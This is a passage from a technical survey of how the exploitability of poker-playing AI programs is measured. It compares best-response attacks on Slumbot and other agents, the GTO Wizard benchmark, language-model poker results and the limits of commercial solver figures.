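CDBR's result is the best lower bound of the three. Even the bottom of its interval, 1,637 mbb/h, is more than twice what a player loses by folding every hand. CDBR won 386 mbb/h more than LBR, which is almost four standard errors. Milec and colleagues don't give the number of hands with these results. If luck varied about as much per hand as in Lisý and Bowling's tests of Slumbot, the margins of error correspond to between a few tens of thousands and about 100,000 hands.

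ISMCTS-BR performs less well relative to other methods than its own paper suggests. Timbers and colleagues compared their result of 1,259 with two of LBR's results against the original Slumbot, 522 and 763, from settings in which LBR could choose its actions in every round. When Milec and colleagues ran LBR against the same target as ISMCTS-BR, LBR won slightly more with a tiny fraction of the computation. ISMCTS-BR also won only about 71% as much as CDBR did with the same four actions. An exact best response with those actions would win at least as much as CDBR, so ISMCTS-BR's near-perfect scores in small games did not carry over to hold'em.

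The reproduced Slumbot probably handles one attack much better than the original did. LBR won 4,020 mbb/h from the original by checking or calling until the turn and then using pot-sized and all-in bets. Milec and colleagues tried the same restriction on the reproduction and found that it no longer helped. However, LBR used only pot-sized and all-in bets in all three results. Against Full Cards, it lost with only those bets but won more than 2,400 mbb/h when it could use other sizes, so the table's 1,774 could be far below the reproduced Slumbot's true exploitability.

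The change in Slumbot adds to earlier evidence that an LBR score depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. In two cases cited by Timbers and colleagues, LBR's result ranged from −867 to 46 mbb/h against the fixed strategy mentioned earlier, depending on which bets LBR considered, and from 496 to 3,763 mbb/h against the original Slumbot. Waiting for the turn no longer helped against the reproduction, so testers can't rely on the setting that worked best in an earlier study. Many papers on newer agents nevertheless report results for only one setting.

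### Agents that learn without search

Several recent agents use neither card abstraction nor search during play. A neural network takes the cards and the betting as input and immediately outputs probabilities for its actions. Researchers can query such a network thousands of times faster than DeepStack, so they can much more easily train an opponent to exploit it.

AlphaHoldem (2022) is the best-known example. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) write that its current network trains against a small league of its own past versions, which a new version joins if its rating is higher than the weakest member's. They also say that AlphaHoldem reaches the level of programs based on CFR, but this claim is about match results and gives no lower bound on exploitability. The training method doesn't guarantee low exploitability either, since beating a handful of past versions is much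 easier than resisting every possible opponent.

OpenHoldem, the testing platform that Li and colleagues released, includes a learning program with the same kind of network and league as AlphaHoldem, and three of AlphaHoldem's five authors also worked on OpenHoldem. As mentioned earlier, that program beat LBR by 336 mbb/h, so LBR gave no positive lower bound on its exploitability. AlphaHoldem might do about as well against LBR, but the two programs may differ in training and final strategy.

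Li and colleagues also propose a stronger test than LBR. They would use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a second agent against a frozen copy of the program, then measure how much the agent wins in a match. Unlike ISMCTS-BR, this agent doesn't need the program's probabilities or a tree search, so it can attack a program that reveals only its actions. However, it has to infer everything from wins and losses in a game where luck plays a large part. Li and colleagues say that its winnings can approximate exploitability, though strictly they are only a lower bound. OpenHoldem also labels its hand-written programs with exploitability levels from "very high" to "low", but these labels are not measurements.

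*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, by Ondřej Kubíček, Viliam Lisý and Tuomas Sandholm, presented the newest of these agents in September 2026. The agent can fold, call, go all in, or draw a bet size from one of five bell curves, rather than choose from a fixed list of sizes. The curves' centers start out spread between a third of the pot and three times the pot. Training moves the centers, changes the widths, and sets how often the agent uses each curve in each situation. The training took four days on one graphics processor.

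This agent averaged a win of 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h over 900,000 hands against the current version of Slumbot, which is effectively a tie. LBR lost to it by 1,623 ± 159 mbb/h. In that test, LBR always checked or called in the first two rounds, then could fold, call, bet the pot or go all in.

DeepStack beat LBR by only 383 mbb/h in the same setting. This agent's larger win more likely reflects a restriction on LBR than much lower exploitability, because the agent is a network that trained for four days, uses no search and only ties Slumbot. LBR has to call any bet before the turn, however bad its cards. Suppose that once in every 100 hands, the agent goes all in for 200 big blinds with cards that beat LBR's four times out of five. LBR loses an average of 120 big blinds on each such call, or 1,200 mbb/h averaged over all hands. Losses on that scale could hide hundreds of mbb/h that LBR wins elsewhere.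 The paper doesn't report how LBR did without this restriction or with other bet sizes.

The agent's training history shows how flaws of this kind can arise. In early runs, later versions kept beating earlier ones while doing much worse against Slumbot. The researchers found that some bets had dropped out of self-play, and the agent's responses to them had deteriorated without practice. They fixed this partly by making the agent choose among its types of action at random 1% of the time. Playing Slumbot exposed this flaw, but it might not have exposed a weakness against bets that neither program makes, because Slumbot uses a limited set of bets.

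The same researchers trained exploiting opponents for the smaller games in their paper, spending up to 24 hours on each. Some of these opponents lost on average in Blotto, a game about dividing resources, so they gave no useful lower bound on exploitability. The paper doesn't report a trained opponent of this kind for hold'em.

### GTO Wizard and its benchmark

The company GTO Wizard sells study tools to poker players. Its program, GTO Wizard AI, combines deep learning with strategies computed during play. In March 2026, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues opened it to other researchers through a public interface, which they describe in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. The researchers' agents play the standard 200-big-blind game, and the system uses AIVAT to remove much of the luck from their results.

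The evidence for GTO Wizard AI's own strength is a 2022 match in which it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. The ±41 is probably one standard error, since that implies a standard deviation of about 16 big blinds per hand, close to the figure for Supremus's match against Slumbot. Supremus won that match by 176 mbb/h over the same number of hands, so the two results are statistically indistinguishable.

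Provost and colleagues also write that the program plays "a strategy with close to zero exploitability", but they give no figure or attack to support this. The win over Slumbot doesn't support it either, because a program exploitable for several hundred mbb/h could easily win that match. Strong programs also still differ on basic decisions. When acting first, GTO Wizard AI never folds two cards of the same suit, and it folds unsuited hands more often than the agent that draws its bets from bell curves. If the two treat a hand differently, at least one of them is making a mistake unless playing and folding that hand are equally good.

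The benchmark measures win rates, and Provost and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They distinguish mistakes that lose chips to an equilibrium opponent from wrong frequencies among actions that are equally good against that opponent. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so the benchmark detects only the first kind of error, and the faulty caller in the earlier river example would get a perfect score.

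Of the language models Provost and colleagues tested against GTO Wizard AI, GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 ± 30 mbb/h over 5,000 hands, compared with 1,362 for GPT-4. (The margin is again one standard error.) Yet before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed could fold most hands to its re-raises and lose very little. GTO Wizard AI doesn't make that adjustment, so the 160 mbb/h doesn't include what an adaptive opponent would gain from it. The researchers think the models are probably highly exploitable, but they didn't build an attacker to measure how exploitable.

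*PokerSkill* (2026), whose title describes language models as capable of expert-level poker, also relies entirely on results against GTO Wizard AI. The reasons it gives are that tests against other opponents would need about 30 times as many hands without AIVAT, and that its experiments had already cost more than $2,500. The results are useful for comparing playing strength but provide no information about worst-case losses.

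The public interface may be more valuable for exploitability research than the rankings. Outside researchers could never play Libratus or Pluribus at will, but they can now play a strong program that computes its strategy during the hand. The expected winnings of any agent that beats it would be a lower bound on its exploitability. An attacker could learn from the results alone, as Li and colleagues propose, or train against an imitation of the program. Either approach would probably need far more than the 5,000 hands used to test each language model.

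### What a commercial solver's figure covers

Poker players often see very small exploitability figures in commercial solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies for situations the user describes. The user typically enters the public cards, the stacks, both players' ranges and a list of allowed bets. The solver then runs until neither player could gain more than, say, 0.5% of the pot by changing strategy. The resulting figure is a real measure of exploitability, but only for the small game the user described.

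The first restriction is the list of allowed bets. In the earlier river example, a solver that allows only a pot-sized bet finds that the caller should call half the time, and it correctly reports zero exploitability for that restricted game. If a real opponent bets twice the pot and the caller still calls half the time, the opponent earns an average of 2 pots with the best hand. The opponent has the best hand half the time, so this is 1 pot averaged over all hands. Perfect calling would have limited the average to 0.83 pots, so the strategy is exploitable for about 17% of the pot.

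Full Cards shows the same problem on a larger scale. It was hard to exploit only when its opponent was limited to bets from its own menu. Solving again after a bet outside the program's menu can reduce its losses, but the solver's original percentage doesn't measure by how much.

The other restriction is fixed ranges, which cause the same problem as in unsafe re-solving. If the user starts the calculation just after a pot-sized river bet and enters the equilibrium betting range, always calling has zero exploitability in the solver, even though it is exploitable for a quarter of the pot in the full river game. A calculation that starts on the flop has the same problem because the players' ranges at that point are fixed.

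A solver's percentage of the pot is also not comparable to a program's exploitability in mbb/h, even after converting the units. In a pot of 20 big blinds, 0.5% is 100 thousandths of a big blind each time the situation occurs. Exploitability in mbb/h is an average over every hand the program plays, and includes every situation an opponent could steer it into. Adding up solver percentages from the common situations would leave out the unusual ones, where an attacker would look first.

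### Search and exploitation research in 2026

The newest search methods have more careful safety guarantees, but most measurements still come from small games. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) continue training a network during play, on the situation the program has just reached. As in DeepStack, the opponent gets a hypothetical choice between taking a fixed payoff and playing on. A small temporary network learns how the opponent would choose, so the program never has to write out the whole subgame.

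They also prove a limit on how far such training can damage a strategy. A penalty of strength η keeps the new strategy close to the old one. If the old one has exploitability ε and the largest payoff is R, training on the whole game to convergence gives a strategy with

exploitability ≤ ε + R√(4ε/η)

The limit is too loose to be very informative about hold'em. With R = 200 big blinds, a penalty strength of 0.2 relative to the largest payoff, and a strategy that starts at 100 mbb/h, it allows exploitability to rise to about 20,100 mbb/h. It also doesn't cover a program that trains separately in each subgame, where the total can exceed the limit. In small games, where Kubicek and colleagues could compute exploitability, their version of safe search substantially improved weak strategies and made strong ones only negligibly worse. Their large-scale test was Battleship, where the program with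 search won over 80% of its games against an opponent without it. The agent with continuous bet sizes could also use this kind of search, but its builders chose to test the network alone.

Other projects in 2026 trained agents to exploit weak opponents rather than to find the worst case of a strong one. Murgoci and colleagues gave an AlphaHoldem-style network a record of the previous hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, it won about 1 big blind per hand from a group of deliberately flawed players, twice as much as the version without that record. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) addressed the risk that an exploiting strategy is itself easy to exploit. Before using a strategy, the agent computes an exact best response to it and rejects the strategy if it could lose more than a set amount. In Leduc hold'em, the strategies it used were exploitable for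 0.15 chips per hand, compared with 2.04 for a simpler method that used the same information about the opponent. The check has to cover the whole game tree, so it can't be applied to full no-limit hold'em.

In one project, an honors thesis at NYU Shanghai, Li (2026) did attempt exploitation in the full game. Li's program, CEO-Poker, models its opponent and shifts between cautious and exploitative play. It did not beat Slumbot, which the thesis calls a strong near-equilibrium benchmark. Three attackers had each won more than 1,200 mbb/h from a reproduction of Slumbot, but they could look up or query the probabilities behind its play. CEO-Poker had to infer its opponent's weaknesses from the hands they played.
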